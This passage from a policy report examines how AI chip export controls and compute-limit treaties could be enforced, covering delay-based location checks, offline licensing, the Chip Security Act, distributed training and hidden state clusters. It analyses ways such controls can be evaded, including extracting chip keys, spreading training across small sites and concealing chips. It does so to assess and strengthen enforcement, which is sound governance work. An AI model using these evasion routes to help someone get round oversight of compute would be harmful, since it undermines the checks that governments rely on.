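4. The delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

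- longest possible time each way: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds
- greatest possible distance: 5 × 200 = 1,000 km

The owner can't prepare the reply in advance, because nobody can predict the random number. The true distance is nearly always shorter than the maximum, because cables don't run straight and every device on the route adds delay. Slowing the reply down would only make the chip look farther away.

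The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary glass fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an authority that wanted to allow for faster links would set the limit at 1,500 km.

### What the reply proves

A valid reply in 10 milliseconds proves that something holding the chip's private key was within 1,000 km of the server at that moment. A circle with that radius covers 3.1 million square kilometres, roughly the area of India.

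This is precise enough for some export controls. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, at the southern end of China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. C4ADS found restricted chips travelling to China through Vietnam and other countries.

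The check is much less useful for a treaty that requires chips to stay in declared buildings. To confirm that a chip is within 10 km, the server would need a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, so in practice inspectors would have to install a server at or very near each site. Without one, an owner could move chips to a hidden building across town and still pass. Inspectors also can't learn from the reply what the chip is computing or who is renting it.

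A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be broken, in storage, on a network isolated from the internet, or smuggled to Shenzhen. If 1% of a million exported chips stopped replying for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 cases to explain. They could learn more from patterns, such as thousands of chips from one order stopping at the same time. If the prosecutors' account of the Supermicro scheme is right, a check of this kind would probably have exposed it early.

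The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared such checks with video inspections, inventory software and other methods. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however often the chip changes hands. That would amount to a registry. The checks would be of little use without one, because a chip in Malaysia is suspicious only if it should be somewhere else.

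### Offline licensing

A location check can reveal that a chip has moved, but the new owner can keep using it. Under offline licensing, the chip would stop working, or slow down drastically, unless its owner kept getting new licences. Each licence is a short piece of signed data, so the owner could load it without connecting the chip to the internet.

Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, a chip security researcher. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some circuitry that the chip needs:

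1. Each block starts with an allowance, which falls as the chip computes.
2. To renew it, the block produces a random number and the owner sends this to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a new licence for that number, if it is satisfied with the owner.
4. The block checks the signature with a key built into the chip and tops up the allowance. If the allowance runs out first, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip fails.

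The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The size of the allowance matters a lot. If a government seized 100,000 H100s just after their owner had renewed the licences for a week, the chips could still perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation before they stopped. That is 24 times the MIRI draft's limit, but only a quarter of 10^26. A strict treaty would need allowances that lasted only hours on the largest clusters.

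Another version, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. At 1%, 100,000 H100s would still do as much as 1,000 at full speed, so the setting would work well against frontier training but poorly for enforcing the MIRI limit.

The harder problem is deciding who issues the licences. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever controls it could shut down another country's AI industry. Licences could require the approval of several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. If it required unanimity, any member could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

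### How ready the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways to govern AI hardware by how ready they are. "Currently deployable" methods exist as working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" methods still need engineering work but no fundamental research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Rating |
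|---|---|
| Analysis of customs and trade data | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Delay-based location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that enforcement built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the work began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. He warns that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such a system.

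Software checks could come much sooner, because the H100 already has the keys and the secure area they need. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a system with several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports a higher estimate from IAPS of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the value of the chips, though it excludes the cost of investigators to follow up leads.

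### The Chip Security Act

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS, the agency that enforces the export controls, currently has no reliable way to know where chips go after their first export. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These devices can help prosecutors build a case, but investigators have to suspect the buyer first.

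The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee later approved its version 42 to 0. It is now one of three export-control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

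The full bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it within days. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Congress almost always passes a defence bill, so this one is much more likely to pass than the bills on superintelligence. With White House support, Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to drop a different chip measure from last year's defence bill, but its influence has weakened since the hearing on Jensen Huang's links to Alice Huang.

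Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Act for the defence bill in June, and its text shows how the system would work, although negotiators may have changed details since. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department could accept several kinds of evidence that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country. They include regular on-site audits, delay-based checks, and statements from a trusted company that keeps continuous control of its chips. The department could ask for different evidence in different regions. Its deadlines would run from the day the Act became law:

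- 210 days: report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose
- 270 days: publish draft rules
- one year: issue final rules and require a security mechanism on exported chips
- two years: assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, with up to two more years to require them

If the president signed the bill this month, the basic requirement would take effect by December 2027 and any stronger requirement by about the end of 2030. The first deadline looks achievable, since IAPS estimates that a software system could take as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also lists checks that could be in place within about a year.

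The Act has weakened as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Under the March 2026 committee version that Rehman quotes, the final rule must require companies to tell BIS when a check fails. Under the June text, the rule "may" require this. Without that duty, a company could learn that thousands of its chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could hide problems before the inspectors came.

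The June text would allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

### Nvidia's software and a first demonstration

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It is unlikely to catch many smugglers, because customers run it on their own chips and can leave it off.

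Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says it put nothing in writing. But his account fits the other evidence. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, using Google Cloud servers as landmarks.

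The demonstration makes it hard to call location checks infeasible, but it is still fair to call them untested, because a full system would have to cover a very large number of chips and withstand smugglers. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first, and BIS could then choose the best or continue to allow several.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that tracking would make the chips less secure. Hoefer warns of new vulnerabilities in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" such features. That overstates the Act's June text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the department to require them.

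The more convincing reply is that a location check needs much less control over the chip than a kill switch does. It confirms the chip's identity and measures how long its response takes, without reading the owner's data or stopping the chip. Any extra software could still contain a flaw, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would be worth stealing. CSET wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers used for the checks, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest.

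Another objection is that foreign customers might avoid chips that report to an American server and buy from Huawei instead. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. In the original U.S. Senate bill, the sponsors argued that tracking could have the opposite effect, because the government could allow larger and faster shipments to countries where it could check on the chips. For now, Nvidia's lead should limit its losses. The risk will grow as Huawei catches up, and it is greatest in countries that already worry about American control.

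Tampering is a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, which might be too expensive for a small reseller, though a government could spend far more. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell when someone has interfered with it. Inspectors would still need access to the chip to examine it.

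Operators of isolated data centres object that their chips cannot respond to a server on the internet, as location checks require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that on-site audits can replace the checks. This is reasonable for an honest military contractor, but it again requires inspectors at the sites that are hardest for outsiders to enter.

The biggest gap is older chips such as the A100, which lacks the secure area that the H100 uses. Even an H100 may need a software update that a smuggler has no reason to install. The Act's main requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would largely not cover a smuggled server already running in Shanghai, and it would not cover Huawei's chips at all.

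Hoefer would prefer better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. These measures could deal with some of the chips that location checks miss, but BIS could use both, with the checks helping it decide which customers and resellers to investigate. CSET similarly concludes that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The checks would also depend on BIS acting on its leads, and some former Commerce officials say it already had evidence of smuggling and did nothing.

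The June text also exempts every chip inside the United States, which has more AI compute than any other country. That makes sense in a law against smuggling, but China could hardly accept it in a treaty, because the American government could move 100,000 chips to a secret site without failing any check. Rehman wants the record of exported chips to be compulsory partly because a treaty could use it later, but inspectors would still have to count the chips inside the United States from scratch.

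## Training spread over many small sites, and thresholds that lose their force

A limit on cluster size works only if clusters below the limit can do little harm. That is becoming less true, because developers are learning to train one model on chips at many separate sites, so a set of small clusters can do the work of a large one. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a small cluster can train a more capable model each year.

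### How distant chips train one model

In ordinary training, the chips share their updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training over them would take about 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

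Low-communication training gets round the problem by making the exchanges rare and small:

1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. The groups then send each other a compressed summary of how their parameters have changed.
4. They average the changes, update the shared model and start the next round.

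The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. They found that groups could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of groups, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

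*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two kinds of developer who want these methods. Large companies want to link their own data centres, mainly to get enough electricity. Startups and volunteers want to pool chips owned by many different people. A covert project would probably be a mixture, with one organisation controlling many small sites.

Distributed training by companies already works well at moderate scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Google's Gemma 4 models trained with this method scored 64.1% on average in tests, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

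### Covenant-72B

As of May 2026, Covenant-72B is the largest published model trained over the ordinary internet. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), anyone with suitable chips could join the training run. At least 70 participants contributed, with up to 20 at a time. They trained separately for 20 minutes, exchanged results for about 70 seconds, and repeated the cycle, so the chips were computing almost 95% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier project with a much smaller model, needed more than eight minutes for each exchange.

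The finished model has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B used roughly half as much training data but benefited from three more years of progress in data selection, which could hide some loss of quality from the training method. The result shows that the method works at this size, but not exactly how much it lowers the model's quality.

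Covenant-72B is still tiny by frontier standards. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the level at which the MIRI draft bans training and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in 14 minutes at 40% utilisation. The participants' sites were also large enough that each would have had to register under the MIRI draft, since each had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents.

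Epoch AI thinks decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If those rates continued, decentralised projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

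That forecast is reassuring for a rule set at 10^26 FLOP or higher, but much less so for the MIRI draft, whose limit is a twentieth of what a network the size of Folding@home could do. The forecast also applies to projects that have to attract volunteers, which a government that already controls the chips doesn't need to do.

Some developers of decentralised training see its effect on regulation as an advantage. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists the properties that make compute governable and describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck those properties create.

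Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed the training thresholds in existing and proposed rules by using sites that are each too small to need registration. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on, which used at most 16 groups of chips and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. But Covenant-72B, which came out after the first version of the simulation, performed better than several of the simulation's assumptions had predicted.

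More lenient rules have a simpler version of the same problem. Ten hidden clusters, each with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents and small enough to escape satellite searches, could together reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months, plus any time lost to inefficiency. A single cluster would need eight years. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips might collectively carry out a large training run, and that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

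### A limit on memory

The MIRI draft already prohibited this kind of training, because it counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site would have to prove that it belonged to a network, and its owner could deny it. The draft's other test, links of more than 25 gigabits a second, would not help, since Google's experiment used far slower links.

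In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Sixteen H100s have that much memory.

In the simplest form of low-communication training, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the memory at one site limits the model's size, however many sites take part. The original rule counted only speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Rahman estimates that the amendment shrinks the largest model a site under the limit could hold by about 60%.

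A developer could respond by training a smaller model on more data, but beyond a certain point this wastes most of the extra compute. It could instead split each copy of the model between sites, which would then have to exchange results during every training step. MIRI estimates that a violator would need five times as many sites and would pay nearly twice as much. Rahman later estimated that the cost would rise by only about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. On either estimate, the amendment makes cheating harder but not impossible, as Rahman accepts.

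The burden on honest owners looks modest, since a standard server with eight H100s has only half the memory that would require registration. However, a university with 20 older 80-gigabyte chips would now have to register, even if their combined speed was well below that of 16 H100s.

### Why people and purchases reveal more than internet traffic

Rahman rates six ways to detect or prevent training spread over many sites. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these measures against a real network.

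| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

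Internet monitoring ranks worst because low-communication training sends little data by design, and encryption hides its contents. Kryś and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about rented chips. They think cloud companies might recognise a divided job from how much data its parts exchange and which addresses they contact, but only if the companies shared their records.

Chip tracking works better because spreading a run across many sites wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips than it would in a single cluster. A registry can show that those chips are missing even if no one finds the sites. Older chips are again the main gap. Google's method can mix chip generations in one run, so a developer could add untracked old chips to newer ones.

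More sites also mean more people who could reveal the operation. Workers have to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would reward people who report violations of the chip export rules. Rahman wants a similar programme for forbidden training runs.

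Inspecting one site could produce evidence that leads inspectors to the rest, but training might continue at those sites in the meantime. When Google's researchers deliberately cut off whole groups of chips during their tests, the training carried on. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. The MIRI draft's yearly cap on inspections and its national vetoes would make this difficult.

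MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. That conclusion seems right for a company or a criminal group, but too confident for a state. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states and rates no measure above medium. Rahman also expects large private purchases of chips to be easy to detect in market economies, yet much of the smuggling into China has probably gone undetected.

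A public network is easier to stop than a secret one. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through a single commercial storage service, so a government could have interrupted the run by ordering the provider to close the accounts. Some developers want networks with no central point. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network would have no off-switch, although none had become fully decentralized by mid-2025.

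### How fast the thresholds lose their force

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute becomes more permissive as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^24 in about four years:

- reduction needed: 10^26 ÷ 10^24 = 100
- years at a factor of 3 a year: log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the main phase of training. Barnett also cites later work and gives a range of 3 to 60 for the yearly factor. A factor near the top of that range would make a fixed threshold almost useless within months.

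Recent evidence from an open project also suggests that three is not too high. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the Marin project's new training recipe is 6.7 times faster in theory than its previous one, and 3.6 times faster on the chips it used. The project introduced both recipes within about a year. Much of the gain probably came from switching to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the model's parameters work on each piece of text. Other developers already used this design, so Marin was partly catching up. Still, Marin shows how quickly a small team can benefit from methods others have published.

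Marin has ten full-time staff. In August 2026 it began training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow efficiency gains. After corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. The table compares that rate with the two ends of Barnett's range. The last column shows when a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip to keep the same protection.

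| Efficiency gain per year | Work that needs 10^26 FLOP now needs 10^24 after | 16-chip limit falls to one chip after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (assumed under the treaty) | 11 years | 7 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 13 months | 8 months |

If the research restrictions worked that well, the 16-chip limit would last between four and five years longer than in the middle row, but it would not be permanent.

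A training threshold also misses some ways of making a model more capable. Ansari describes several, including giving a finished model more computing time before it answers, and fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. Distillation can give a small model many of the abilities of a larger one. One researcher he cites concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail.

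Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The researchers who want to raise the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP are trying to keep a law meant for leading developers from covering too many ordinary ones. A ban on dangerous abilities has to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient, because a model that needs less compute to reach the same abilities is just as dangerous.

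### What governments could do about it

Barnett considers the memory limit a possible first step against training spread across many sites. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, but they would then have to find many more sites and intrude on more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks competent adversaries might evade this. Another option is to give the search to intelligence agencies.

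As training becomes more efficient, both the training threshold and the maximum size of unmonitored clusters would have to fall. Another researcher cited by Ansari warns that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

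He therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. These would be hard to verify, since researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. The restrictions would also become much less effective if AI systems could do the research, because officials can track leading scientists but not every copy of a model. AI companies already use their models heavily in their own research, so this problem may arise before any treaty is in place.

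Barnett rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse and progress in training across sites as difficult to reverse. Governments can in principle recall or destroy chips, but they can't withdraw a method that thousands of people have read about. If governments intend to restrict research, this is a good argument for doing it early.

### Would a ban have to cover all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Ansari calls his view the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) argues that "AI" is a loose label for many uses of ordinary computing, which depend on devices, networks, data and software spread around the world. No state has authority over all of these. His later paper, summarised in The Living Library's *It's just distributed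 computing*, concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead, and warns that broader controls would damage free expression and competition.

The main reply is that frontier training uses a very small and unusual part of the world's computing. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Cambridge research centre LCFI, puts the relevant chips at about one in 400,000 chips produced. Sastry and colleagues and an article in Lawfare both argue that such chips are easy to detect, count and withhold. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number needed. They expect export controls to remain useful, and the largest companies to stay ahead because they can use the same methods on far more chips.

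This reply is convincing for a rule with a high threshold. A government can regulate clusters of 10,000 H100s and leave phones, office computers and most data centres alone. Mueller's argument is stronger against the MIRI draft, which covers three of his four elements: racks small enough for a university, the connections between them, and research into better software. If efficiency kept tripling, the draft would eventually have to cover ordinary gaming computers too.

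However, Mueller's alternative would leave developers free to train anything they liked, which supporters of a ban want to prevent. Rules for medical, financial or military applications take effect when someone uses a model, and a covert project would have no public application to regulate.

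## Could a state hide a large cluster? Two studies

A government that wanted to hide a cluster could waive permits, order the power company to keep quiet and put soldiers around the site, which no company can do. Two analyses from 2026 help show how much these advantages matter. One is about how many chips China could keep out of an agreement with the United States, and the other is about whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed without anyone noticing.

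### The agreement in Plan A

The estimate for China comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group calls the course of action it recommends "Plan A". In the scenario, the American government acts with unusual foresight, while other governments behave as usual and cheat when it suits them. The United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

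Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets both countries keep training more capable models, up to a limit that they raise together. In the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two governments would jointly supervise the chip factories, find existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. He thinks the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, put its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

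### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would find most of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Outside researchers have located only 46% of the world's AI compute, but a government can demand records that outsiders never see.

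The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the total that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Of those 200 million, China could obtain between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before any allowance for the United States finding the chips later.

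One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents:

- 500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the world's total

Other estimates are similar. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its draft treaty, but acknowledges that nobody knows. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. The table is based on the assumption that the hidden chips all work on one training run at 40% utilisation.

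| Hidden chips (H100e) | Origin of the figure | Share of 200 million | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Bottom of MIRI's guess | 0.005% | 8 years |
| 500,000 | Plan A's covert branch; top of MIRI's guess | 0.25% | 2 months |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 0.33% | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 million | Plan A's median | 0.75% | 3 weeks |
| 2.8 million | Top of Plan A's range | 1.4% | 10 days |

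The most lenient of the treaty proposals described earlier, those by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, ban training at 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster with 0.25% of the world's compute could break even that limit in two months, so even a small hidden share is a problem for a treaty with a fixed limit. Plan A instead aims to keep any hidden project well behind the open ones.

The shares in the table are small partly because the scenario assumes so much growth. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to lose track of. Among the scenario's 200 million chips, they would be about 0.3%. If the two governments reached an agreement next year, or if chip production grew more slowly, the chips already smuggled into China would be a much bigger problem than the scenario suggests.

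The difficulty of hiding chips also depends on which country is hiding them. Chinese customers owned about 6% of the world's AI compute in the ownership figures described earlier, not counting smuggled chips. China would have to divert nearly a quarter of that compute to hide 1.4% of the world's total. Five American companies own more than 70%, so the US government could hide the same amount by diverting 2% of their chips. China would probably want a separate estimate for the United States before it signed.

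The assumption of competent American enforcement is optimistic too. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways of monitoring compute without another country's help, which suggests they don't yet have everything the estimate requires. Some former Commerce officials also say their department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Nobody can check the range against experience, because no such agreement has existed and records of past cases would leave out covert projects that succeeded.

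### How weak signs add up

Scher and Thiergart suggest that, besides looking for buildings and chips, investigators could follow payments for raw materials and data-centre parts and check where the relatively few leading experts in AI and chip-making are working.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise recommends starting with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, then using informants and intercepted communications, as agencies have done with secret weapons programmes. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a covert project and see which researchers agree to join or which chip owners offer to rent to them. It further proposes using lie detectors in interviews with officials who would know about a secret project, though it says governments should fund research on the technology first.

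A simple calculation shows why several weak methods could work well together. Suppose that five kinds of evidence each have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden cluster in any one year:

- chance that all five fail in one year: 0.8^5 ≈ 33%
- chance that at least one succeeds in one year: 67%
- chance that at least one succeeds within three years: 1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%

This works only if the methods fail independently. A state that controls its banks, customs service and power companies could suppress three kinds of evidence with a single order. The other two methods would together have a 36% chance of detecting the cluster in a year.

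Most evidence is also ambiguous. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China has a hidden cluster. They then notice that a group of chip engineers have all stopped publishing, which is four times as likely if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. After two more independent signs of the same strength, the odds are 64:9, or 88%.

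At 88%, the analysts would be very worried, but they would still be wrong about one time in eight. The AI Futures Project's range covers compute that China could take without *unambiguous* evidence reaching the United States, so it includes cases like this one, in which American officials strongly suspect a violation but can't prove it.

The percentages in these examples are invented, and any public model of detection would also have to rely heavily on guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

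More monitoring might not settle the doubts either. An article in the defence policy publication War on the Rocks argues that every extra check can expose strategically valuable information. Governments therefore limit the checks, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more checks. The agreement could then break down even if no hidden cluster existed.

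### Whether 0.25% is enough to matter

Alexander reports that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. A reader in the online discussion of the scenario was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since Plan A's pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, so the hidden project has one chip for every 200 that the open projects use for research.

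That explains the direction of the result better than its size. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's work would take the hidden project 200 years. On one reading, the scenario puts the hidden project's success in about 2044. The forecast must therefore assume that extra compute has diminishing returns, that the hidden project learns a great deal from everyone else, or both.

It would have plenty to learn from. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so that no company or government can hide a breakthrough. The scenario accepts that a covert project would see virtually all of these discoveries. The effect of that depends on how fast training methods improve. In the scenario, the world has 400 times as much compute as the hidden project when the pause begins. The time until the hidden cluster could do work that would have needed all 200 million chips at the start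 is:

- if efficiency triples each year: log 400 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.5 years
- if efficiency improves by 50% each year: log 400 ÷ log 1.5 ≈ 15 years

The comparison is crude, because chips wear out and the open projects would be improving too. But it suggests that "north of a decade" is plausible only if the agreement slows algorithms down a lot. The AI Futures Project agrees that leaks are a problem, and says they are one of the main reasons Plan A relies on more compute for progress instead of better algorithms. Unlike chips in a guarded data centre, better algorithms spread to hidden projects.

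Some readers doubt that governments could slow algorithmic progress enough. One describes a company that publishes a paper too vague for others to reproduce, while its own regulator ignores the problem and foreign regulators take months to respond. This reader expects such rules to slow progress by at most half. According to another participant, one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because the duty to publish would not discourage research enough by itself.

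A hidden project could also make its own discoveries. MIRI cites early research that found developers had produced about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100s. A covert project with 500,000 H100s could easily run experiments on that scale, although confirming that a new method works on large models would take far more computing power than those experiments.

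If governments had halted research everywhere else, they might not know what a hidden cluster could achieve. MIRI discusses having an international body run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with as many chips as a covert project might have, to see how far it gets. MIRI has not decided whether this would be a sensible security test or a case where "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". The shadow project might itself develop the kind of AI that the treaty exists to prevent.

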